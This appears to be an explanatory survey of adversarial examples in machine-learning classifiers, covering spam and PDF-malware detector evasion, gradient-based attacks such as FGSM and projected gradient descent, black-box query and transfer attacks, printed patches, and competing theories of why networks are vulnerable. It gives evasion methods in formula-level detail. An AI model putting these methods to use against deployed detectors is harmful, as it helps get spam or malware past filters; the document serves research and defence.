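# Adversarial examples in deployed classifiers, and when to test before release or correct afterwards

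## Classifiers, small input changes and the decision to release

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter sorts email into junk and legitimate mail, a car's vision system sorts road signs by type, and hospital software may sort scans by whether they show signs of disease. Nearly all modern classifiers learn from examples, and many work well enough that people rely on the results. But someone who alters an input in the right way, often very slightly, can make these classifiers give a wrong answer even though a person would still judge the altered input correctly. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

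Adversarial examples have been a known problem since 2004, and they have no full remedy. The people who build and regulate classifiers must therefore decide how much testing to require before release, and how much to rely on monitoring the system in use and fixing what goes wrong.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most classifiers compute a score before choosing a category. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, describe how a common type of early spam filter did this. During training, the filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate email. It gives the word a positive weight if it is more common in spam and a negative weight if it is more common in legitimate email. For each new message, the filter adds up the weights of the words and blocks the message if the total is above a fixed threshold. Neural networks compute their scores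 by passing an input through layers of simple arithmetic units whose settings come from training, and these calculations are much harder to interpret. They usually produce one score per category and choose the category with the highest score.

A spam filter errs when it blocks a legitimate email (a false positive) or delivers spam (a false negative). Lowering the threshold for blocking makes it block more spam and more legitimate email, so false negatives fall and false positives rise. Raising the threshold does the reverse. Moving the threshold changes how common each mistake is without making the filter better at telling spam from legitimate email.

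*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) reports a test of a spam filter on 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. The filter gained one point for a correct decision, lost one point for delivering a spam message, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate email. The penalty for blocking legitimate email determines how probable spam must be before the filter should block a message. If that penalty is 10 and the filter estimates the probability of spam as p, blocking scores p − 10(1 − p) points on average and delivering scores (1 − p) − p. Blocking is therefore better only when the odds of spam, p/(1 − p), are above 5.5 to 1.

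| Penalty for blocking a legitimate email | Odds of spam required before blocking | Spam delivered (of 481) | Legitimate email blocked (of 2,412) | Spam delivered once the spammer adds words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 to 1 | 94 | 2 | 481 |
| 100 | 50.5 to 1 | 124 | 1 | 481 |
| 1,000 | 500.5 to 1 | 165 | 1 | 481 |

Moving from the top row to the bottom saves one legitimate email but lets through 71 more spam messages. That may well be the right choice for email, where losing a message can matter a great deal and one more advertisement hardly matters. In cancer screening, a missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm.

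The last column shows the results when Dalvi and colleagues simulated a spammer who knew the filter's weights and could add up to 20 words to each message. Words typical of legitimate email carry negative weights, and enough of them will cancel out whatever made the message look like spam. All 481 spam messages got through at all three thresholds. Overall accuracy at the lowest penalty fell from 96.7% to 83.3%, slightly below the 83.4% that a filter would score by blocking nothing.

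### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The history *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field's beginnings to this work on spam. The spam filters were linear, meaning they did little more than add up weights, and many researchers hoped that more complex classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013, two groups independently found evidence against this.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked several detectors of malicious software hidden in PDF files. The detectors counted keywords in a file's internal structure. The simulated attacker could only add keywords, since removing content might break the file. Adding five to ten was almost always enough to get past a linear detector, and the same general method also worked against non-linear detectors, including neural networks.

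The other group worked mainly on images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made barely visible changes to photographs that caused a leading image classifier to label practically any picture they chose as an ostrich.

*Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) gave adversarial examples their name. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described the changes to the inputs as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". They are intentional because an attacker searches for the change that does the most damage.

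In the formal version, x is the input (for an image, a long list of brightness values) and y is its correct category. The attacker picks a change δ from a permitted set and succeeds if the classifier gives its highest score for x + δ to any category other than y. The permitted set usually contains every change up to a maximum size ε, called the perturbation budget. Researchers pick ε small enough that y should still be the correct category after the change.

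There is more than one way to measure the size of a change to an image. The maximum-change measure is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker may alter every pixel as long as no value moves by more than the limit, ε. The Euclidean measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so many small changes count together. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers by their resistance to attack, uses both. On a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1, its limit for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs, is 8/255 by the maximum-change measure or 0.5 by the Euclidean one. For the larger images of ImageNet, the maximum-change limit is 4/255.

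A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255, the maximum-change budget and about 3% of the range, gives a Euclidean distance of roughly 1.7, more than three times the Euclidean budget of 0.5. Changing a single value by 0.5 exactly meets the Euclidean budget but is about sixteen times the maximum-change budget. The two budgets therefore permit different attacks, and a result for one does not carry over to the other.

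Neither measure captures how similar two images look to a person, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes. A more basic complaint is that real attackers seldom need to be subtle. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give the example of someone illegally streaming a boxing match past a copyright detector. The streamer can crop the picture or film a television screen, and the viewers will put up with it. Gilmer and colleagues therefore prefer a broader definition, in which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the idea of a budget does not work at all for AI chat models. If a model should never produce a certain kind of harmful text, the attacker has no original input to stay close to.

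Tests with small perturbation limits are still useful. A classifier that fails at a limit of 8/255 will also fail against a less restricted attacker, who can make all the same changes. Passing is less informative, because a less restricted attacker might still succeed.

### What the attacker knows

Attackers also differ in what they know about the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes white-box, grey-box and black-box attackers. White-box attackers know everything about the classifier, including its internal settings. Black-box attackers know little or nothing about it and may only be able to submit inputs and see the answers. Grey-box attackers fall in between. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, which testers make mainly to see the worst case.

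Lowd and Meek measured how much secrecy helps a spam filter. They trained two types of filter on email that Hotmail users had labelled, and counted how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through. A spammer who got no feedback from the filter and guessed at useful words from public collections of text needed up to 150. With the ability to send test messages, a spammer needed only 30. This spammer finds a message that the filter only just blocks, adds one dictionary word at a time, and keeps the words that get it into the inbox.

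Biggio and colleagues found an even smaller gap between attackers with full and limited knowledge when the classifier was a detector for malicious PDF files. The less informed attacker knew which keywords the detector counted and what type of classifier it was, but not its internal settings or training data. This attacker labelled just 100 sample files by querying the real detector, trained a substitute on them, and used the substitute to work out the attack. The altered files evaded the real detector only slightly less often than those of an attacker with full knowledge. Szegedy and colleagues similarly found that many of the altered images that fooled one neural network also fooled another trained on entirely different examples. Keeping a classifier's workings private therefore makes an attack more laborious, but a developer cannot count on it to prevent one.

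### Three questions about a classifier in use

One of the networks in Szegedy and colleagues' study, which read handwritten digits, shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. The network misclassified 1.54% of ordinary digits that it had not seen in training. When the researchers added random noise to images from the training set, with a typical change of 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate was 4.3%. When they instead chose the changes to cause mistakes, a typical change of 0.065 per pixel, less than a quarter the size of the noise, was enough to produce errors on every image.

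A system has separate error rates for ordinary inputs, unusual inputs, and inputs that someone has chosen to make it fail.

Ordinary inputs are the easiest to test. A developer can check the system's answers on a representative sample of the inputs it will receive, and can expect a similar error rate after release. Unusual inputs are harder to test because someone has to think of them first. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a classifier that has learned to tell cats from dogs and is then shown a fish. People cannot always guess which inputs will be unfamiliar to the system. However, no attacker is choosing these inputs to cause errors, so RobustBench measures performance on naturally degraded images as an average over types and severities of damage.

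An average error rate is a poor guide to how a classifier handles inputs an attacker chooses. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around an image would be very unlikely to hit. Their rarity is no protection against an attacker who can search for them. A classifier can therefore have a low error rate under noise and a 100% error rate under attack, as the digit network did.

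### Testing first or correcting later

Pre-deployment testing is testing that a developer must carry out, and that the system must sometimes pass, before release. Iterative deployment means releasing a system early or in stages, monitoring it and correcting it in use. Most systems get some of both, so people usually disagree about how much of each to do.

Biggio and Roli make a similar distinction in computer security between proactive and reactive defence. A proactive designer works out likely attacks, simulates them and prepares countermeasures before the system goes live, while a reactive designer studies attacks and responds after they arrive. Their example of reactive defence is image spam. In 2005 spammers began putting their text inside pictures, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with tools that recognised known spam images or extracted text from pictures. The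 spammers then blurred the pictures with random noise, and defenders trained new classifiers on the images' visual features. Image spam eventually declined, but a lot of it reached people's inboxes in the meantime.

For ordinary inputs, it is fairly easy to choose between testing before release and correcting afterwards. More testing gives a better estimate of the error rate, but at some point the improvement is no longer worth the delay. Unusual inputs make a stronger case for a cautious first release, because real use will produce situations that no tester imagined. Inputs chosen to cause errors are difficult for both approaches.

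Testing before release puts the developer at a disadvantage because the attacker moves second. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker has to move first, because the defender can then collect examples of the attack and train against them. Before release, the developer must instead commit to a system that will withstand whatever anyone later tries. Lowd and Meek concluded that the true effectiveness of a spam filter "cannot be known until deployment". According to Rando and colleagues, even resistance to small, bounded changes, which they call a "toy" problem, remains largely unsolved. A rule that no classifier may go into use until it has no adversarial examples would keep nearly all of them out of use, including many that do far more good than harm.

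There is evidence in favour of correction after release. Lowd and Meek found in preliminary tests that frequent retraining worked well against added words. Dalvi and colleagues built a filter that took the spammer's strategy into account. At the lowest penalty, the number of spam messages that got through fell from 481 back to 93, and the filter blocked no legitimate email. That result depends on the generous assumption that the filter's designer knows what the spammer can do and what it costs. When the researchers let the two sides keep responding to each other, their strategies never stabilised. Words that had helped the spammer in one round stopped working in the next and became useful again in the round after that.

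Release also helps the attacker, because anyone with access to the classifier can send it test inputs. In Lowd and Meek's experiments, this access reduced the number of words an attacker had to add to get spam past a filter from 150 to 30. The developer can correct only the failures that somebody notices, and by then some attacks have already succeeded. For a spam filter, that means a few unwanted emails, but for a system that reads road signs, the first evidence of a successful attack could be a crash.

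## How a small change flips the output, and why

An attacker who knows a neural network's internal settings can use the calculation that trains the network to find small changes that will fool it.

### Following the gradient

Training software measures a network's error with a number called the loss, which falls as the network gives the correct category a higher probability. To reduce the loss, the software computes the gradient, a list of how fast the loss would rise or fall if each internal setting increased slightly. It then adjusts each setting slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

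An attacker leaves the settings alone and computes the gradient for the input instead. For an image, this gives one number per brightness value, and the sign of that number shows whether a slight increase in the value would raise or lower the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The attacker runs the original image x through the network and computes the gradient of the loss for the correct category. The attacker then replaces each number in the gradient with its sign, +1 or −1, and multiplies by ε, the perturbation budget, which makes every change as large as the maximum-change measure allows. Adding these changes to x gives the altered image x′. The attacker can ignore the size of each number in the gradient because this measure limits each value in the image separately, so changing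 an unimportant value doesn't reduce how much an important one can change.

Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example is a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled a panda with 57.7% confidence. They set ε to 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. When the researchers submitted the pattern of changes alone, GoogLeNet's top label was not gibbon but nematode, a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence.

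The method also works on whole test sets. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the pixel values by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves the digits easy for people to read. A simple linear classifier then got 99.9% of them wrong. A neural network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Sending low-confidence cases to a person to check would have caught few of these errors.

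The one-step method uses the gradient at the original image, but the gradient changes as the image does. Projected gradient descent, which Madry and colleagues applied to this problem in 2017, repeats the step and recomputes the gradient each time:

x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x(t))]

Here x(t) is the image after t steps and α is the size of each step, usually a fraction of ε. After each step, Π pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from where it started. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) used 50 steps of ε/4 and ran the search five times for each input. Without Π, 50 of these steps in one direction would move a value by 12.5ε. To get a particular wrong answer, an attacker computes the loss for that category instead and moves the image in the direction that lowers it.

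Finding the most damaging change within the budget is usually too hard to do exactly, as Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) explain in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*. But an attacker needs only one change that works, and gradient methods reliably find one. A tester whose search fails can't conclude that no such change exists, because a better search might still succeed.

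### Attacks without the classifier's settings

An attacker who cannot see a classifier's settings can compute gradients on a substitute network, since many adversarial examples that fool one network also fool another. Different classifiers also tend to make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits with a neural network and tested a simple linear classifier on them. When both classifiers were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, although nine wrong digits were possible. This agreement would be very hard to explain if adversarial examples came only from random quirks of individual networks.

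An attacker without a good substitute can estimate the gradient by sending queries. If the classifier returns a score, the attacker can change one value slightly, resubmit the image and see which way the score moves. A typical image for a modern classifier has about 150,000 values, so estimating a single gradient this way would take about 150,000 queries. Practical attacks use fewer queries by changing many values at once in random patterns and combining the results. If the classifier returns only a category, the attacker can start from an image that gets the desired wrong answer and move it gradually towards the original, keeping only the moves that preserve the wrong answer.

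Some adversarial examples also survive printing. In an example from OpenAI, a classifier labelled an altered picture of a washer as a safe, even after someone had printed the picture on ordinary paper and photographed it with a smartphone. Printed patches don't have to be subtle. The attacker can use any pattern, but only within a small area such as a sticker. To design the pattern, the attacker simulates the sticker in many images, at many sizes, positions and angles, and adjusts the pattern using the average gradient. The patch can work in scenes the attacker never saw.

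### Why many tiny changes add up, and random ones do not

A linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, shows how invisible changes can have a large effect. Consider a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three values per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, for a total of 150,528 values. Suppose that each weight is either 0.01 or -0.01, and that the attacker may change each value by 2/255, or about 0.8% of the range.

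The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one. Each change then adds about 0.00008 to the score, and the total is

150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 11.8.

If the signs are random instead, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. What typically remains grows with the square root of the number of values:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.03.

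Classifiers with two categories commonly use the logistic function to convert the score into a probability, with a score of 0 becoming 50%. Raising the score by 11.8, from −5.9 to +5.9, raises the probability from 0.3% to 99.7%. Raising it by 0.03, starting from 0, raises the probability from 50% to just under 51%.

The attacker's advantage over random noise is 388 here, the square root of the number of values. With three values it would be 1.7, which may be why the effect seems so strange to people used to three dimensions.

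A test with random noise can therefore miss the weakness completely. Running more tests barely helps, because the largest shift in a million random patterns would typically be about 0.15. Stronger noise does not help much either. Even if the noise could move every value by the full width of the scale, the typical shift would be 3.9, a third of what the attacker achieves with changes too small to see.

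Real networks behave in much the same way. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained 45 networks, each to tell apart two of the ten categories in CIFAR-10. Small adversarial changes fooled the networks on most images. For each image where the attack succeeded, the researchers also tried 2,000 random changes at each of several sizes, up to ten times the size of the attack. These mostly failed, even when they made the picture hard for a person to recognise.

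Sutton and colleagues found that adding noise during training did little to reduce vulnerability and caused a large drop in accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit network with two kinds of random noise, and it still got 86.2% of adversarial digits wrong with one and 90.4% with the other, about the same as the 89.4% without noise.

### Are neural networks too linear?

There are several theories of why adversarial examples exist, and they imply different remedies. If networks are too linear, designers should make them less so. If networks rely on clues that people do not use, training has to discourage that reliance. Other theories suggest collecting more data or building wider networks, and some mathematical results suggest that no remedy exists for certain problems.

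Neural networks are not linear overall, but designers build them largely from parts that respond linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues, who proposed the linear theory, argued that this makes networks linear enough for the arithmetic in the example above to apply.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested two predictions of the theory. The first was that a single step along the gradient should usually be enough to flip the output, and it was. The second was that adversarial examples should fill broad, continuous regions, because the direction of the change is what matters. When they steadily changed an image of a digit along the gradient direction, the wrong answers formed a continuous stretch. Szegedy and colleagues had instead pictured adversarial examples as scattered pockets.

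The linear theory also predicts that strongly non-linear classifiers are harder to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a radial basis function network, which gives confident answers only for inputs close to patterns it has stored. It still got 55.4% of the adversarial digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. However, this kind of network generalises poorly to new inputs.

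Later work counts against a literal reading of the theory. A network built from straight-line parts divides the possible inputs into regions and is exactly linear within each one. If linearity explained everything, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the network's response bends more along the attack direction than along a random one. The arithmetic can still roughly hold, because a response can bend many times and still rise overall.

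More recently, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, directly varied how sharply the response of a network's units bends as their inputs change. They trained the networks on adversarial examples and measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. Robust accuracy was highest at a moderate amount of bending and fell when there was less or more. They trained each version only once, but the pattern held for two network designs and three training methods. Too little bending does seem to reduce robustness, as the linear theory suggests, but adding more does not always help.

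The linear theory shows that many small weights can add up to a large weakness, but it also doesn't explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit.

### Predictive clues that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Photographs may contain faint patterns that help predict the category but that people do not notice. Because training rewards accuracy, a network will use these patterns as readily as ears or tails. An attacker can then flip the output by changing the patterns, without changing anything a person would see.

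In the formal version of the theory, a feature f is any calculation that turns an input x into a number, and the category y is either +1 or −1. The feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so that it tends to point to the correct category. It is robust if this average stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each input. According to the theory, ordinary training picks up many features that are useful but not robust.

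Ilyas and colleagues tested this with deliberately mislabelled data:

1. They took each training image, say a dog, and picked a different category for it, say frog.
2. They altered the image slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a frog. A person would still see a dog.
3. They labelled the altered image "frog" and put it in a new training set, in which nearly every label looked wrong to a person.
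4. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary, unaltered images with correct labels.

When the new labels were random, the new network still classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It had learned something useful from the adversarial changes, which suggests that they were not meaningless flaws of the first network.

In a harder version, every dog image was labelled "frog", and each of the other categories also got a fixed wrong label. A network that learned only what people can see would then call real dogs frogs and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the faint changes even though the visible content pointed to a different answer.

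Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and added a variation devised by Preetum Nakkiran. They altered the images so that the changes fooled one network but not others trained in the same way.

| Training set (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy on ordinary test images: Ilyas and colleagues | Accuracy on ordinary test images: Crawford and colleagues |
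|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 33.4% |
| Non-transferring changes, random labels | not tested | 11.3% |
| Non-transferring changes, fixed wrong labels | not tested | 7.8% |

Networks learned almost nothing from the changes that did not transfer. Some adversarial examples therefore seem to exploit real patterns in the data, which other networks learn too, while others seem to exploit quirks of one network. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this, and claimed only that useful but fragile features are enough to cause the problem.

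This division also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar photographs will learn many of the same faint patterns, so an attack on those patterns should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network.

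Crawford and colleagues then estimated how often an ordinary attack relies on quirks. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and compared the copies' outputs before and after each successful attack. In the table, an attack counts as a quirk if it shifted the copies' outputs by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two categories. The table also covers networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding settings where small changes to the network's own weights do little damage.

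| Largest change per value | Ordinary training: robust accuracy | Ordinary training: attacks using quirks | Sharpness-aware training: robust accuracy | Sharpness-aware training: attacks using quirks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

With a very small perturbation budget, most successful attacks used quirks of the attacked copy. At 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, nearly all used patterns that the other copies shared. The quirks may well still be there at the larger budget, but the gradient then leads mostly to the shared patterns. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between quirks and shared patterns is blurred.

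Sharpness-aware training removed many of the quirks but did not protect the shared patterns. To manipulate those patterns, an attacker had to change each value by about 0.013 (roughly 3/255), the same as with ordinary training. In networks trained on adversarial examples, the attacker had to change each value by 0.051 (about 13/255). A developer who tested only with tiny changes could mistake the removal of quirks for a general improvement.

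Ilyas and colleagues also suggested that the weakness lay in the data, a claim that has held up less well. They used a network trained on adversarial examples to rebuild the training images to contain mainly robust features. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, robust accuracy at 3/255 was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% from the original images. At 8/255 it was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on adversarial examples. Most of the attacks that succeeded at 8/255 again used fragile patterns that other copies shared. Crawford and colleagues concluded that the new network had built fragile features out of the supposedly robust ones. Removing fragile features from the data is therefore not enough, because the features a network uses also depend on how it processes the data.

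### Too little data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) suggests that classifiers may be vulnerable to small changes because their training sets are too small. It studies a simple problem in which each category is a cloud of points in d dimensions. A single example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning one that also withstands small changes to every value can take a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of d, whatever the training method.

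This result is compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues. It concerns how much data a developer needs to train a robust classifier, while they explain why ordinary training does not produce one. The mislabelled-image experiment does count against the cruder idea that adversarial examples are accidents of a small training set, because a network that had learned only accidental patterns would not score 63.3% on new photographs. If the fragile patterns are real, ordinary training on more photographs should make a network better at using them. The extra data should make it more robust mainly when the training method also penalises fragile features.

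### The geometry of many dimensions

A more pessimistic theory is that adversarial examples follow from the number of values in an input. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied classifiers that tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other, in a space with many dimensions. They proved that if a classifier gets even a small fixed fraction of a sphere wrong, a typical point on that sphere lies very close to an error. The distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. In the same year, Shafahi and colleagues proved in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* that for certain classes of problems no classifier can avoid adversarial examples.

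These theorems are sound, but they apply to photographs only if photographs meet their assumptions. People still recognise the altered images, so some way of classifying most photographs must withstand these changes. Crawford and colleagues' results also show that the number of input values alone does not determine robustness. Their CIFAR-10 networks all took 3,072 input values, yet robust accuracy at 3/255 was 3.7% after ordinary training and 83.2% after training on adversarial examples.

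Geometry better explains why a classifier can be accurate, stable under noise and easy to attack at once. In Sutton and colleagues' simplest model, each of two categories fills a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and the classifier draws its boundary halfway between the two centres. If the centres were only 0.1 apart in three dimensions, the balls would overlap almost completely, and the classifier would do little better than guessing.

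With 10,000 dimensions and points spread evenly through each ball, Sutton and colleagues' formulas give the classifier an error rate of at most about 2 in a million. Errors are this rare because, in so many dimensions, a random point is hardly ever far from its ball's centre along any one direction. Along the line between the two centres, its typical distance from its own centre is 0.01, and the boundary is 0.05 away.

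Nearly every point is also within 0.1 of the boundary, a twentieth of the ball's width, so an attacker who knows the right direction can push it across with a change of that size. A random change of up to the same size crosses the boundary at most about 3 times in 100,000, because hardly any of it goes in the right direction.

In this model, the two categories are close together by assumption. It shows how the three properties can coexist, but not why a trained network's boundary should be so close to photographs of cats and aeroplanes, even though the two look very different to a person.

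### Features that share neurons

Research from 2025 and 2026 looks for the cause in how networks represent features. A layer of a neural network outputs one value per neuron, but may have to represent many more features than it has neurons. For example, the image classifier ResNet-18 chooses among the 1,000 categories of ImageNet using only 512 values. A layer can represent the additional features through superposition, in which each feature is a pattern across several neurons and the patterns partly overlap.

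Overlap causes interference. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its pattern, then a later layer that looks for feature j receives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other features and vⱼ · vᵢ measures how much two patterns overlap. In an ordinary image few features are present at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can weakly activate many features whose overlaps all push in the same direction. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear example, with features in place of pixel values.

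Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition, the sharing of neurons among features, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained toy networks to pass 100 features through 20 neurons. They controlled the amount of sharing by changing how often each feature appeared, since rarer features led to more sharing. Networks that shared more were generally more vulnerable, and training on adversarial examples reduced both sharing and vulnerability.

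Stevinson and colleagues ran a more exact test using an artificial task in which each input value counts as evidence for one category, and the correct answer is the category with the most evidence. This let them calculate the correct answer after any change to the input. When the network had fewer neurons than categories, they could predict the best attack from the overlaps alone. Projected gradient descent found almost the same attacks, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random changes score about 0.

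Once the network had as many neurons as categories, the patterns stopped overlapping, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. This is hard to explain if the weakness always comes from the data, because none of the evidence in this task is fragile or misleading.

The experiments also suggest that attacks transfer partly because different networks arrange their overlaps in similar ways. Networks trained from different starting points arranged their overlaps differently when the input values varied independently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the values varied together in a regular pattern, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

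The evidence that shared neurons cause adversarial examples is weaker for real image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output of networks trained on CIFAR-10. With two neurons in that layer, the overlaps between categories strongly predicted how an attack would affect the scores of categories other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten neurons, one per category, the correlation was 0.16. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that robust accuracy stayed low and roughly flat as the layer widened. It should have risen sharply if sharing in this layer were the main weakness. Earlier layers may still share neurons, or these attacks may exploit something else. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that sharing is enough to cause adversarial examples but is not necessary for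 them.

Nobody can yet count the features in a full-sized network directly, and the indirect measures disagree. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a layer's activity into features. The autoencoders worked better on versions of ResNet-18 that resist attack, which they take as a sign that features share neurons less in those versions. According to Shi and colleagues, a 2025 study by Bereska and colleagues estimated the number of features in use and found that it can increase as a network becomes more robust. Both estimates depend on how well the autoencoder recovers the network's real features, so it is still unclear how much of the vulnerability of ordinary image classifiers comes from shared neurons.

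## Small changes that nobody intended

Small changes can flip a classifier's output even when nobody is trying to fool it, such as when a camera moves slightly, software compresses a photograph, or a patient makes a typing mistake. An accidental change is much less likely to cause an error than one of the same size that an attacker has searched for, but a classifier in daily use processes many inputs with accidental changes.

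### Shifts of a few pixels

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six ready-made image classifiers on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet. They cut a square out of each photograph, then cut a second square one pixel further along the diagonal. A person cannot tell the two apart, but five of the networks changed their top answer for 5% to 14% of the photographs. They also shrank each photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. The same networks then changed their answer for 11% to 29% of the photographs, although few real images are small pictures on a black background.

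Azulay and Weiss trace the problem to a shortcut that saves computation. These networks apply the same pattern detectors at every position in the image, which should help them cope with shifts, but some layers then keep only every second position and discard the rest. Suppose a detector responds only when an ear is exactly at the centre of its view. After the shortcut, the network registers an ear centred on an even-numbered pixel but misses one centred on an odd-numbered pixel. In one of the networks, these shortcuts together keep only one position in 60 in each direction, so the design guarantees an unchanged answer for only one shift in 3,600. Training on shifted copies helps mainly with images that resemble the training set.

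Larger and newer networks handle small shifts better. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) compared several networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, including ResNet-50, which the earlier study also tested, and DINOv2, a much larger network from Meta. They measured how often a random shift changed the label and how many photographs had at least one permitted shift that changed it. They also tried a remedy in which a program scores every possible crop by a fixed rule and gives the network only the top-scoring one. After a small shift, the same crop usually still scores highest, so the network receives exactly the same pixels.

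| Network | Accuracy | Label changed, random 1-pixel shift | Label changed, worst 1-pixel shift | Label changed, random shift (limit 9 pixels) | Label changed, worst shift (limit 9 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 8.4% | 30.2% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 2.4% | 6.6% | 4.1% | 15.8% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.7% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 10.1% |

AI models that answer questions about pictures have the same weakness. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) moved 560 pictures sideways by 4 to 16 pixels. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, changed its answer for 8% of the shifted copies, and 19% of the pictures had at least one shift that changed it. The figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were 7% and 17%. The changes were concentrated in a minority of pictures. Each picture had eight shifted copies,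 so changes spread at random would have affected about half the pictures. Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that models were much more likely to be right about pictures for which their answers stayed the same. An operator could therefore submit a few shifted copies of each picture and send it to a person if the answer changes.

### Blur, noise and compression

The standard test for ordinary image damage is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from ImageNet photographs. It covers 15 types of damage, including noise, several kinds of blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Some types are harder than others, so the score compares each classifier with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. For each type of damage c,

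corruption error = (sum of the classifier's error rates at the five levels) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the five levels).

The average over all 15 types, multiplied by 100, is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

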